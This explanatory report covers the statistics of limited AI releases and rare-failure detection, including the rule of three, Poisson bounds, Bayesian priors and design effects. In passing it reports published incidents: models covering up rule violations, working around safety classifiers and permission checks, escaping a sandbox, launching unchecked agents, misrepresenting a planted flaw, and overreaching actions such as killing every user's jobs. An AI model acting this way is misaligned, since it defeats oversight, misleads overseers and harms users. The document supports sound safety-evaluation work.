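# How much a limited AI release can reveal about rare failures

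## Limited releases and the scale at which rare failures matter

In a limited release, an AI developer gives a new model to a restricted group of users before full release, when all the intended users get access. The restricted group, or the share of traffic that the developer sends to the new model, is called the cohort. Developers do this partly for safety, though they may also have commercial or technical reasons. Real users bring tasks that test suites don't contain, so if weeks of use reveal nothing alarming, the developer has some reason to expect the model to behave well after full release.

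The strength of those grounds depends on how rare the worrying behaviour is. A trial with a few hundred users will quickly expose a model that insults one user in fifty. If a model deletes a customer's files once in a million conversations, the same trial, and even much larger ones, will probably miss it. That model may delete files many times a day once hundreds of millions of people are using it.

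### Kinds of cohort

The most readily available group for a limited release is the developer's own staff. In early 2026, the AI company Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws, to its staff first. The fullest account is in the model's *System Card* (2026), the report of test results that Anthropic published alongside it. For 24 hours, Anthropic kept the model out of its internal coding agents and let only a small testing group use it, while specialists ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. The specialists found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, and on February 24 Anthropic opened an early version to internal use.

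Anthropic next gave invited partners access to Mythos Preview. In April it announced that it would not make the model generally available, and offered it to organisations that maintain important software infrastructure, for cybersecurity work only. The system card mentions "a small number of partners", and Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published the same day, mentions a small set of external customers. Neither gives a count. Anthropic has continued to limit access to its least restricted models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that the company released Fable 5 for general use in June and gave Mythos 5 to a few trusted partners. Anthropic had also let some customers run their own tests on Fable 5 before its release. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use Fable 5.2, while organisations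 in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2, the same model with looser safeguards.

An opt-in preview is easier to join, since anyone who meets a simple condition, often having a paid subscription, may try the new system. A recent example is Dots, OpenAI's always-on personal agent, though it is a product rather than a bare model. OpenAI opened it in late September 2026 to subscribers on its Pro and Business Premium plans, according to 赛博禅心's *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (2026), a Chinese-language account of the launch.

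The developer can also route a random percentage of traffic to the new model. Users don't have to apply, and may not know they are using it. There are few public examples with a stated percentage, but 1% of a service that handles a billion sessions a day would be ten million sessions a day. Because the share is chosen at random, it also resembles the full user population, unlike staff, security firms or paying enthusiasts.

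The kind of cohort made a visible difference with Mythos Preview. The 24-hour window missed the most concerning behaviours Anthropic eventually saw, which emerged during the monitored internal use that followed. That use produced a few dozen significant incidents. In one, a researcher asked the model to stop a single evaluation job and it took down every user's jobs. A small pilot with outside partners produced no reports of serious incidents. Differences between model versions may not fully explain this, because although nearly all the internal incidents involved earlier versions, some outside pilot users had those versions too. The evidence also differs, because Anthropic searched its internal traffic automatically, whereas its statement about the partners concerns what they reported.

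Anthropic's explanation of the miss applies to small cohorts generally. Many of the worst behaviours are rare, so spotting them takes a large number of transcripts. The automated tester also struggled to imitate very long transcripts. Limiting access to a few people makes it harder to cover the variety of settings that appear in wider use. Finally, a 24-hour deadline pushed the testers towards the most blatant failures.

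### What counts as one failure

A failure is a unit of use, such as a session, that contains a harmful behaviour, such as deleting a file, lying about finished work or encouraging a suicidal user. The failure rate is the probability that one unit contains the behaviour. Exposure is the number of units observed so far. Power is the probability that a cohort of a given size shows at least one failure when failures occur at a stated rate. If the true rate is one in a million sessions and a cohort produces 10,000 independent sessions, the power is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000, or about 1%, so about 99% of such cohorts would show no failures.

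The default unit in what follows is the session, meaning one conversation or one run of an agent. Developers publish rates in many other units, and the same behaviour can look negligible or alarming depending on the choice. If each of k units has a small, independent failure probability p, the chance of at least one failure among them is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which is close to k × p as long as that product is small. Take a failure that occurs once in ten million turns, a turn being one reply from the model, and assume ten turns to a session and ten sessions per user per week:

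| Unit | The same failure, expressed in that unit |
|---|---|
| Turn | 1 in 10,000,000 |
| Session | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| User, over one week | 1 in 100,000 |
| User, over one year | about 1 in 1,900 |
| Week, with 1,000 users | one failure every 100 weeks |
| Week, with 1.2 billion users | 12,000 failures |

The model is the same in every row. A developer with a thousand-user cohort could expect to wait almost two years for the first failure, but after full release could expect more than one a minute.

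Converting a per-session failure rate into a per-user rate assumes that failures are independent. If the same few people experience all the failures, the per-user rate falls while the per-session rate stays the same. A rate in one unit therefore can't be converted into another without knowing how the failures cluster.

### The scale of full release

The 1.2 billion in the table comes from OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), which gives it as the company's collective weekly users in September 2026. It counts people, so the number of sessions has to be assumed. One session per user per week would mean about 170 million sessions a day, and six would mean just over a billion.

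At one million sessions a day, a failure rate of one in a million produces one failure a day on average. At 100 million sessions it produces 100, and at one billion it produces 1,000. Whether that is tolerable depends on the harm each failure does. A thousand garbled recipes a day would matter little, but a thousand wiped databases would be a scandal. If a failure could cost many lives, even one a day is far too many.

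Agents, which run commands and change files, account for more of the severe failures. They are used less than chatbots, but their use is now substantial. OpenAI put the weekly users of its agent products ChatGPT Work and Codex at over 35 million, according to 三易生活's *OpenAI发布多个新品，ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿* (2026). If each user ran an agent five times a week, a failure that occurs once in a million runs would happen about 175 times a week.

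### Published rates of rare misbehaviour

Anthropic ran automated classifiers over logs of internal use and published rates for several kinds of failure this rare. The Mythos Preview figures below come from the Anthropic card already described, and the later figures come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, a single model in two configurations. A completion is one output from the model, and a transcript is the record of a whole session.

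| Model | Behaviour | Unit | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, earlier versions | Clear cover-up of a rule violation | Claude Code transcript | below 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Mythos Preview, mostly earlier versions | Attempt to get round a restriction | Completion | below 1 in 10,000 |
| Mythos Preview, earlier versions | Clearly dishonest behaviour, such as planting a software flaw and presenting it as a discovery | Completion | below 1 in 500,000 |
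| Mythos Preview, all versions | Confidential material placed on externally accessible web pages | Completion | below 1 in 500,000 |
| Fable 5.1 | Working around a safety classifier or a broken permission check | Completion | below 1 in 10,000 |
| Fable 5.1 | Preparing to launch further agents with permission checks switched off | Completion | below 1 in 100,000 |

All of these figures are upper limits, and they count only what the classifiers caught. They are also hard to compare because they use different units. An agent run may contain a hundred completions, so a rate of one in 10,000 completions could mean a workaround in as many as one run in a hundred. Anthropic puts concealment by the earlier versions of Mythos Preview at under 0.001% of interactions in internal testing and under one in a million Claude Code transcripts. These two limits are compatible, but a reader who saw only the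 first would think the behaviour might be ten times as common.

A measured failure rate depends on the setting as much as on the unit counted. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 tried to circumvent restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, a rate it called comparable to that of Mythos 5. Yet Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, about 21%, of a hacking exercise set by the UK AI Security Institute. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the task was to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, the institute had left internet access on, and the usual cyber safeguards were off. The two figures can both be right, because a run is much longer than a completion, the exercise encouraged aggressive hacking, and the two counts cover different behaviours. But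 anyone who assumed that the 0.01% figure applied to every use of the model would not have expected the results of the exercise.

The choice of denominator can also change a failure rate, even when the behaviour counted stays the same. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search that year for cases in which the company's models had broken into outside companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. A first scan covered roughly 141,000 transcripts in which Anthropic thought the model could have reached the internet, and it found three cases, or one in 47,000. After a fourth case came to light, Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts of tests, training and other internal activity. It found no others as serious, so the four cases amounted to one in 120 million. The second rate is so much lower mainly because the wider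 search included transcripts in which the model had little or no opportunity to break in. The first rate is the better guide to what happens when a model with hacking skills gets an unexpected internet connection, though three cases are a weak basis for any rate.

OpenAI's best-known figures on rare events measure the state of the user. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations containing explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, so the newsletter Platformer calculated that the two user shares amounted to 560,000 and 1.2 million people. If the shares have held, 1.2 billion users would mean 840,000 and 1.8 million people, but OpenAI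 warned that its estimates might change materially as its methods and its users' behaviour changed.

A one-in-a-million failure can arise from figures like these, though they are not themselves failure rates, since the model may answer such a person well. If one message in 10,000 comes from someone who may be psychotic, and the model mishandles one in a hundred of those, the failure rate over all messages is one in a million. A model can therefore be quite unreliable with a vulnerable group and still have a very low overall failure rate.

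The psychosis figures also hint that the troubling messages are concentrated among certain users. If the 0.01% of messages were scattered at random, the 0.07% share of users would imply an average of only seven messages per user per week. If people send more than that, the troubling messages must come from fewer users than random scattering would produce.

### Three questions for a cohort

A developer can use a limited release to investigate whether a failure occurs at all, the highest rate at which it might occur, or whether it occurs more often than with the previous model. These questions need very different amounts of evidence, but people tend to treat them as one when they call a trial "clean".

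One observed failure is enough to show that a model can fail in that way, even if the group testing it is small and unrepresentative. While an outside partner was testing Fable 5.1, the model exploited a weakness in its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it, and read files it should not have been able to reach. Anthropic reports that this happened in one of thousands of trials. The partner then searched its older records and found that Fable 5 had done the same thing unnoticed. If a limited release turns up no failures, the strength of that evidence depends on the release's statistical power, which is its chance of detecting a failure that occurs at a given rate.

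A trial without failures puts an upper limit on the failure rate only if the developer also reports the number of sessions. After n independent sessions without a failure, the highest rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence is about 3/n, a shortcut known as the rule of three. For the cohort of 10,000 sessions, that is about one in 3,300, which would still allow about 300,000 failures a day across a billion daily sessions. Deliberate testing also struggles with rare failures. Anthropic's staff discussed behaviours so rare that no feasible number of simulated investigations could characterise them well, and the company regards this as an inherent limit of behavioural testing.

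A release decision often depends on how the new model compares with the one it will replace, but this comparison is very hard to make for rare failures. Suppose the old model fails on average once in a million sessions and the new one twice, and each runs for a million independent sessions. There is still about a 39% chance that the new model will fail no more often than the old one in those sessions.

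Models are easier to compare on cases where failures are common. OpenAI chose difficult mental-health conversations and had clinicians judge the models' responses. On a sample of 677, the clinicians found 39% fewer undesired responses from the new GPT-5 model than from the older GPT-4o. OpenAI cautions that error rates on its hard test sets do not represent ordinary traffic, so the result supports the claim that the new model handles those cases better but does not show its overall failure rate.

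Even with plenty of events, something besides the model may have changed between the two periods. Anthropic judged that Fable 5.1 gets round restrictions at a rate "probably below" that of Mythos 5, but that it may misstate the user's wishes slightly more often when passing work to other agents. The company added that the second difference might come from changes to its internal safeguards and to the instructions those agents receive, in which case the comparison would be little evidence about the model.

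## How many sessions it takes to see or exclude a rare failure

A developer can estimate how many sessions a cohort needs by assuming that every session has the same probability p of containing the failure, independently of the others. Real use departs from these assumptions, mainly because many sessions come from the same few users. The departures usually make seeing no failures weaker evidence that the failure is rare, so it is safest to treat the estimated session counts as minimums.

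### The chance of seeing at least one failure

One session passes without the failure with probability 1 − p. Two sessions both pass with probability (1 − p)², and n sessions all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The cohort's power is whatever remains:

power = 1 − (1 − p)^n

For small p, 1 − p is almost exactly e^(−p), where e is about 2.718, so the power is close to 1 − e^(−pn). Here pn is the average number of failures in a cohort of n sessions. When pn is one, as with a million sessions and a one-in-a-million failure, the power is only 63%, so more than a third of such cohorts would show no failures.

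For 95% power, e^(−pn) has to equal 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so pn must be about 3 and n about 3/p. The same calculation gives an n of about 0.7/p for 50% power and 4.6/p for 99%. The last column of the table shows how long a cohort would take to reach 95% power if it received 1% of the sessions on a service that handles a billion a day.

| Failure rate | Sessions for 50% power | Sessions for 95% power | Sessions for 99% power | Time to 95% power at 10 million sessions a day |
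|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 690 | 3,000 | 4,600 | 26 seconds |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6,900 | 30,000 | 46,000 | 4 minutes |
| 1 in 100,000 | 69,000 | 300,000 | 460,000 | 43 minutes |
| 1 in 1 million | 690,000 | 3 million | 4.6 million | 7 hours |
| 1 in 10 million | 6.9 million | 30 million | 46 million | 3 days |
| 1 in 100 million | 69 million | 300 million | 460 million | 30 days |
| 1 in 1 billion | 690 million | 3 billion | 4.6 billion | 300 days |

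An invited cohort takes far longer to reveal rare failures. A thousand users running ten sessions a week each would have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-10,000 failure at least once within three weeks, but would need nearly six years for a one-in-a-million failure. Raising that chance to 99% takes only about 50% more sessions. At either level, a failure ten times as rare takes about ten times as many sessions.

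The same calculation applies to drug trials. *Rare adverse events in clinical trials* (Onakpoya, 2017) explains that a trial needs 3,000 subjects for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a reaction that affects one patient in 1,000. Most medicines reach the market after studies in relatively few people, so doctors keep looking for rare reactions afterwards.

The test suites that AI developers run before release are often smaller than that. Kaur (2026) reviewed eight widely used suites in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, and the largest had 2,100 prompts. A model that fails on one prompt in 10,000 has an 81% chance of getting through 2,100 independent prompts without a failure. Even a modest cohort can produce more than 2,100 sessions in a day.

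### What a trial without failures excludes

After the trial, the developer knows the number of sessions, n, and wants to estimate the failure rate, p. If no session failed, the obvious estimate is zero. The usual textbook margin of error is then also zero, which is wrong. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997), a methods paper from emergency medicine, warns that the common approximations don't work in this case and that researchers often report no confidence interval at all.

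A better approach is to find how high the rate could be before a clean trial would become surprising. A clean trial has probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. This is the basis of the rule of three, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out for doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). The approximation is good even for small trials. With 20 patients, it gives 15%, while the exact figure is 14%.

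In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations. No patient in any of the series had died or lost a limb through injury to a major blood vessel. The upper bounds on that risk still ranged from 0.4% to 12%, because some of the series were so small. Eypasch and colleagues thought it premature, or even irresponsible, to recommend an operation based on one such series.

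Two developers with identical trials and no failures could publish upper bounds that differ by almost a quarter because they used different kinds of interval. Many programs report a two-sided 95% interval, which allows a 2.5% error at each end. GraphPad's *The meaning of “95% confidence” when the numerator is zero* points out that with no events this interval gives 97.5% confidence. Its upper limit is then about 3.7/n, compared with about 3/n for a one-sided 95% bound.

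A model can have a nonzero failure rate even if a test finds no failures. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) is named for the engineering standard of 99.999% reliability, or one failure in 100,000 attempts. For nine combinations of a language model and a question template, the researchers saw no failures within a budget of 100,000 runs, but they thought some might emerge with a larger budget. A model with a failure rate of one in 100,000 has a 37% chance of completing 100,000 runs without a failure. After such a result, the upper bound on the failure rate is three in 100,000, three times what the standard allows.

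When a trial produces no failures, the lower bound on the failure rate is always zero. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) reports a lower bound of zero for a model whose samples contained nothing harmful. The failure might be impossible, but a trial of any length without failures is also compatible with some positive rate.

Power and the upper bound come from the same equation and are easy to confuse. To calculate power, the developer chooses a failure rate before the trial and works out how likely the cohort is to expose it. To calculate the upper bound, the developer takes the trial's result and works out which rates would have made it unlikely. Neither figure is the probability that the model is safe. If a trial with 95% power against a one-in-a-million failure finds nothing, the probability that the rate is below one in a million isn't necessarily 95%,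 because it also depends on how plausible higher rates were before the trial.

A developer that will release a model only if it can exclude a failure rate of one in a million might plan a trial of 3 million sessions. The trial can exclude that rate only if no failures occur. A model with half that failure rate would average 1.5 failures in the trial and would have only a 22% chance of having none. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) gives the same 22% for a limit of one in 100 and a true rate of one in 200. To have an 80% chance of passing, the model would need a true rate of about one-thirteenth of the limit.

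### Trials with one or more failures

A single failure is easy to explain away. The log may be incomplete, or the user may have wanted the file deleted. A developer may therefore want enough sessions to see several failures, which requires the probability of each possible count. For exactly k failures in n sessions, that is the binomial formula:

C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k sessions fail. When n is large and failures are rare, C(n, k) is close to n^k/k!, where k! means 1 × 2 × … × k, and the last factor is close to e^(−pn). Writing μ for the average number of failures, pn, turns the expression into the Poisson formula:

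μ^k × e^(−μ) / k!

McGill University's course notes *The Poisson Distribution* (2003) include the classic example of soldiers killed by horse kicks. Ten army corps recorded 122 such deaths over 20 years, an average of 0.61 per corps per year. The Poisson formula uses that average alone to predict 108.7 corps-years without a death, and the records show 109.

The chance of at least m failures is one minus the sum of the probabilities of 0 to m − 1 failures. The next table gives the number of sessions that makes this chance 95%, and the upper bound after a given number of failures.

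| Number of failures | Sessions for a 95% chance of at least this many | 95% upper bound after exactly this many in n sessions | That bound for 1 million sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 3.00/n | 1 in 333,000 |
| 1 | 3.00/p | 4.74/n | 1 in 211,000 |
| 2 | 4.74/p | 6.30/n | 1 in 159,000 |
| 5 | 9.15/p | 10.51/n | 1 in 95,000 |
| 10 | 15.71/p | 16.96/n | 1 in 59,000 |

If a failure occurs once in a million sessions, a 95% chance of seeing it at least ten times takes 15.7 million sessions, about five times as many as the 3 million needed to see it at least once. A cohort of 3 million sessions has an 80% chance of showing at least two failures but only about a 0.1% chance of showing ten. A developer that insists on ten examples before it takes a problem seriously would almost certainly ignore a one-in-a-million failure in that cohort.

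The bounds in the table are Poisson approximations to the Clopper-Pearson bound, which is exact for independent sessions. For k failures, it is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would have a probability of 5%:

C(n, 0)(1 − p)^n + C(n, 1)p(1 − p)^(n − 1) + … + C(n, k)p^k(1 − p)^(n − k) = 0.05

When k = 0, only the first term remains, which gives the equation behind the rule of three. Software usually solves the general equation by taking the 95th percentile of a beta distribution, which describes quantities between 0 and 1, with parameters k + 1 and n − k. *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for testing AI agents, relies on the two-sided version of this interval for its formal guarantee. Whatever the true rate is, the interval contains it with at least the stated probability, but it is sometimes wider than necessary.

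A single failure gives very little information about how often the behaviour occurs. After one failure in a million sessions, the 95% lower bound is about one in 20 million and the upper bound about one in 211,000, nearly a hundredfold range. The range is still wide after a few failures. For a test in which Anthropic's Claude 2 gave a response judged harmful on four of 328 prompts, Kaur used the exact method to calculate a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%.

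With a larger cohort, a developer can also approve a model that occasionally fails. The developer that wanted to exclude a rate of one in a million could run about 19.4 million sessions and accept up to 12 failures, because the upper bound on the failure rate would still be one in a million. A model that fails once in two million sessions would then pass about 82% of the time, compared with 22% in the smaller trial.

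### What a clean share of traffic leaves possible

When a developer sends a fixed share of traffic to a new model, the rule of three translates directly into failures after full release. Let f be the cohort's share, and let its n sessions contain no failures. Full release over an equal period, at the same volume of use, involves n/f sessions. At the upper bound of 3/n, those sessions would contain 3/f failures on average:

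(3/n) × (n/f) = 3/f

If a 10% cohort has no failures, there could therefore still be about 30 in the full release. The figure is about 300 for a 1% cohort and about 3,000 for a 0.1% cohort. For a second group the same size as the cohort, it is three. Iwasaki and Yoshida (2005), in *Statistical Inference for the Occurrence Probability of Rare Events*, explain the rule of three this way: after no events among n patients, three among another n would be quite possible.

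A day without failures in a 1% cohort is consistent with 300 failures a day across the full service, whatever the service's size. A larger service gets a tighter upper bound on its failure rate, but it has proportionally more sessions that could fail. Running the cohort for longer reduces the daily figure, because 30 days without failures is consistent with 300 failures over the 30 days, or ten a day.

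An invited group's share of sessions can be tiny. If a thousand people each use a model about as much as the average user of a service with 1.2 billion users, they account for one session in 1.2 million. A week without failures in that group is compatible with 3.6 million failures in the first week of full release. Hardly anyone would expect that many, but the reasons for expecting fewer have to come from outside the trial.

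Even a trial that covers all of a service's traffic and finds no failures can exclude, at 95% confidence, only rates that would average three or more failures over an equal period. To exclude a failure that happens once a day across the service, the developer would need three days of full traffic without a failure. By then the model has been fully released, and if the failure did happen once a day, it would already have occurred three times on average.

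### Telling two models apart

Comparing a new model with an old one takes more data still, because chance affects both counts. If the rates are p₁ and p₂, the approximate number of sessions needed for each model is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, counting errors in both directions, and the 0.84 provides 80% power. For failure rates of two in a million and one in a million, each model needs 7.84 × 3 million, or about 23.5 million, sessions. The thousand-user cohort would take 45 years to produce that many.

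The reason is that the counts fluctuate. A Poisson count typically varies by about the square root of its average, which is its standard deviation. With a million sessions each, one model averages two failures and the other averages one, so the gap of one is smaller than its standard deviation of 1.7. With 23.5 million sessions each, they average 47 and 23.5 failures. The gap of 23.5 is then 2.8 times its standard deviation of 8.4, which is just enough for the observed gap to pass the threshold of 1.96 standard deviations in four trials out of five.

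Larger differences take far fewer sessions to detect. The McGill course notes tabulate the requirements. If the old model fails once in a million sessions, detecting a tripling of that rate takes about 7.8 million sessions per model, and detecting a tenfold increase takes about 1.1 million. Detecting a 20% increase takes about 431 million, and a 10% increase about 1.6 billion. A cohort can realistically catch a new model that fails far more often than the old one, but it will usually miss a modest increase in a rare failure.

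How informative a comparison is depends on the number of failures observed. Kaur calculates that a tester needs 4,670 prompts per model to detect a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. The worse model would average about 47 failures on those prompts, the same as when comparing rates of two in a million and one in a million. Comparing the lower rates takes thousands of times more sessions only because failures are so much rarer.

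With very few failures, an exact test is safer than the formula. If two models have the same failure rate and equal exposure, each failure is equally likely to come from either. The chance that all the failures come from the same model is then 6% if there are five and 3% if there are six. So even if the old model never fails, the new one must fail at least six times for the difference to be significant at the 5% level.

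When the old model has already served billions of sessions, the developer knows its failure rate almost exactly and needs only about half as many sessions with the new model to detect a doubling. This works only if the old sessions resemble the new ones.

In *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, Quigley, Revie and Dawson argue that the rule of three is too pessimistic for choosing between two options, because it compares the worst case for one with the actual record of the other. They suggest 2/(5n) as a best estimate of the risk after n trials without an event. In one of their examples, a hospital changes its treatment of sepsis and sees no preventable deaths among 50 patients, when the national figure was one in 100. They estimate the hospital's risk at 0.8% and read this as a reduction. But even with no improvement, there would be about a 60% chance of seeing no preventable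 deaths among 50 patients. The estimate may be a sensible single number when a decision can't wait, but the hospital's record is hardly evidence that the change worked.

### Combining a clean trial with prior beliefs

The calculations so far have used only the trial's own data. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a probability distribution describing how plausible each failure rate seemed before the trial, and updates it with the results. For this problem statisticians usually choose a beta distribution, written Beta(*a*, *b*), whose average is *a*/(*a* + *b*). After *n* sessions without a failure, Beta(*a*, *b*) becomes Beta(*a*, *b* + *n*). The prior is therefore roughly equivalent to having already seen *a* failures in *a* + *b* sessions.

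When someone wants a prior that expresses no particular opinion, there are several standard candidates. The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats all failure rates from 0 to 100% as equally likely. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), puts more weight near the two extremes. With plentiful data the choice hardly matters, but after a million clean sessions the results are quite different:

| Prior | Average failure rate after the trial | 95% upper bound after the trial |
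|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 1.0 per million | 3.0 per million |
| Jeffreys, Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 per million | 1.9 per million |
| Beta(0.1, 0.1) | 0.1 per million | 0.6 per million |

The uniform prior almost exactly reproduces the rule of three. After a 1% cohort with no failures, it implies an average of about 100 failures over an equal period of full release, against about 50 with the Jeffreys prior. The average and the bound both shrink towards zero as the beta prior's first parameter does. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) concludes that none of these priors is really neutral when no events have occurred. They are also unrealistic, because each gives a 50% chance that the failure happens more than half the time.

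Winkler and colleagues prefer to include what is already known about the risk. In their example, taken from Hanley and Lippman-Hand, an established X-ray contrast agent causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new one has caused none in 167. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the new agent's risk. Winkler and colleagues instead start from a prior that has the old agent's risk as its average and a 95% chance that the new risk is below 0.75%. After the 167 patients, their upper bound is 0.11%, about a sixteenth of the rule-of-three figure.

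They also warn that a high estimate isn't always the cautious one. The newborn daughter of one of them was the first baby to test positive in a trial screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negative results. Her chance of having the disorder was 1.8% using the rule-of-three bound as the test's false-positive rate, but 5.3% using the average from their own prior, so the supposedly cautious value made the danger look smaller. A developer that used an upper bound on its old model's failure rate as the baseline could make the same mistake, because the new model would look better by comparison.

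An informative prior can also account for nearly all of a low upper bound that seems to come from the trial. Suppose a developer's old model fails once in a million sessions, and the developer uses Beta(1, 999,999) as the prior for the new model's failure rate. This prior has the same average as the old model's rate and an upper bound of 3.0 per million. After 10,000 sessions without a failure, the bound is 2.97 per million. The rule of three, which uses only the trial data, would give 300 per million. Almost all of that hundredfold difference comes from assuming that the new model resembles the old one, and a new model may well have acquired a new way to fail.

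The conclusion depends just as much on the starting assumptions if the developer thinks the failure may be impossible. Suppose it assigns a 50% probability to a rate of exactly zero and spreads the other 50% uniformly over all possible rates. After 10,000 clean sessions, the probability of zero rises to 99.99%. If the alternative to zero is instead a rate of one in a million, the probability rises only to 50.2% after the same sessions. The results differ because most of the rates in the uniform alternative are so high that a failure would have appeared almost at once.

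Kaur's measure of the evidence is the factor by which a clean result should change anyone's odds between two specified failure rates, so it doesn't require agreement on a prior. If the rates are one in a million and one in two million, 10,000 clean sessions reduce the odds of the higher rate by only 0.5%. Reducing them tenfold takes about 4.6 million clean sessions.

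## Many sessions from few users

The calculations so far have treated a cohort's sessions as independent, but one person's sessions tend to resemble each other. If a model handles someone's first request well, it will probably handle their next forty similar requests well too, so those forty add little evidence. A million sessions may therefore provide no more information than a few thousand independent ones.

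### Why sessions resemble each other

People return to the same tasks, in the same language and often with the same saved instructions. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) describes a user in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, who revised the same time-travel story in more than 30 of them. If the model wrote the first version without trouble, the thirtieth was unlikely to reveal a problem.

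Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot over six months of 2024 and found that individuals' habits changed very little. The variety of their tasks and subjects even shrank by roughly 10–30% between the first and last quarters of their active days. Copilot use as a whole changed mainly because new users arrived with different habits.

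Businesses and automated systems produce even more uniform sessions. A company's application typically sends the model the same hidden instructions with every request. A script may send thousands of prompts that differ in only a few words. Hicke and Tomlinson traced huge spikes in later WildChat traffic to prompts that used identical templates for jobs such as translation. According to Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026), its coding agent, Claude Code, splits work into smaller calls to the model, which the company's analysis labels as distinct tasks. A developer that counted each call as an independent observation would greatly overstate its evidence.

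Sessions from different users can also be alike. In an earlier edition of the index, Anthropic (2026) reported that the ten most common tasks made up 32% of its business customers' traffic and 24% of use on its Claude.ai chatbot.

### The design effect

Medical and educational researchers face the same problem when they randomise whole clinics or classes instead of individuals. They measure how alike the members of a group, or cluster, are with the intracluster correlation, ρ. *An imbalance in cluster sizes does not lead to notable loss* defines ρ as the proportion of the total variance that comes from differences between clusters. In a limited release, the natural cluster is the user. A user's sessions are no more alike than sessions from different users if ρ is 0, and all have the same outcome if ρ is 1.

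Suppose each user has a constant failure rate, and these rates average p. Once a user has had one failure, the chance that another of their sessions fails is p + ρ(1 − p), which is almost exactly ρ when p is tiny. With a correlation of 0.05, we would therefore expect about one in 20 of that user's other sessions to fail.

*The intracluster correlation coefficient in cluster randomisation* (1998) gives the variance of a cluster's average as the variance between clusters plus the variance within a cluster divided by its size, m. More sessions per user reduce only the second part. Comparing this total with the variance of m independent sessions gives the design effect, the factor by which correlation inflates the variance:

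design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Dividing the number of sessions by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent sessions that would be equally informative. With 100,000 users, 50 sessions each and a ρ of 0.05, the design effect is 3.45, so the 5 million sessions are as informative as about 1.45 million independent ones. However long the trial runs, the effective sample size can't exceed the number of users divided by ρ, which is 2 million here.

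Equal use is unrealistic, and unequal use makes the loss much larger. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* gives a version that allows for it:

design effect = 1 + ((1 + CV²)m − 1)ρ

Here m is the average number of sessions per user, and CV, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation of sessions per user divided by that average. If the same 100,000 users still average 50 sessions but CV is 3, the design effect is 1 + (10 × 50 − 1) × 0.05, or about 26. The 5 million sessions are then equivalent to about 190,000 independent ones. If none of the 5 million fails, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate of roughly one in 64,000, compared with one in 1.7 million if all the sessions were independent.

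Cohorts with more sessions per user lose even more information. A thousand users with a thousand sessions each produce a million sessions, but with a ρ of 0.2 these provide only about as much information as 5,000 independent sessions.

A developer will rarely know ρ before the trial. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* reports that most intracluster correlations lie between 0 and 0.20, although the full range is very wide. That makes 0.05 a moderate assumption for many outcomes, but ρ may be different for rare AI failures. If one user's unusual software setup makes an agent delete files every time, ρ for that failure is close to 1.

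### Why the average failure rate does not fix the power

The design effect describes how precisely a trial estimates an average, but the chance of seeing any failure depends on how many users can experience one. Suppose 100,000 users have 50 sessions each and the average failure rate is one in a million sessions. The expected number of failures is five, however the risk is spread among users.

If all users are alike, the power is 1 − e^(−5), or about 99%. If instead only one user in 100,000 is susceptible, and the model fails in a tenth of that user's sessions, the average rate is the same. A susceptible user in the cohort would almost certainly have a failure within 50 sessions, but there is a 37% chance that the cohort contains no such user, so the power is only about 63%.

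If one user in a million is susceptible and the model always fails for that user, the chance of seeing any failure in the cohort falls to about 10%. Nearly all cohorts with failures would show 50, all from one person. After full release to 1.2 billion users, the model would fail in every session for about 1,200 people.

For N users with m sessions each, a susceptible share s and a failure rate q among susceptible users, the formula is:

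power = 1 − [1 − s(1 − (1 − q)^m)]^N

The term (1 − q)^m is the probability that a susceptible user gets through all m sessions without a failure. The outer square brackets contain the probability that a randomly chosen user, susceptible or not, shows no failure. If users' personal failure rates, λ, follow some other distribution, that probability becomes the average of (1 − λ)^m over users:

power = 1 − (average of (1 − λ)^m)^N

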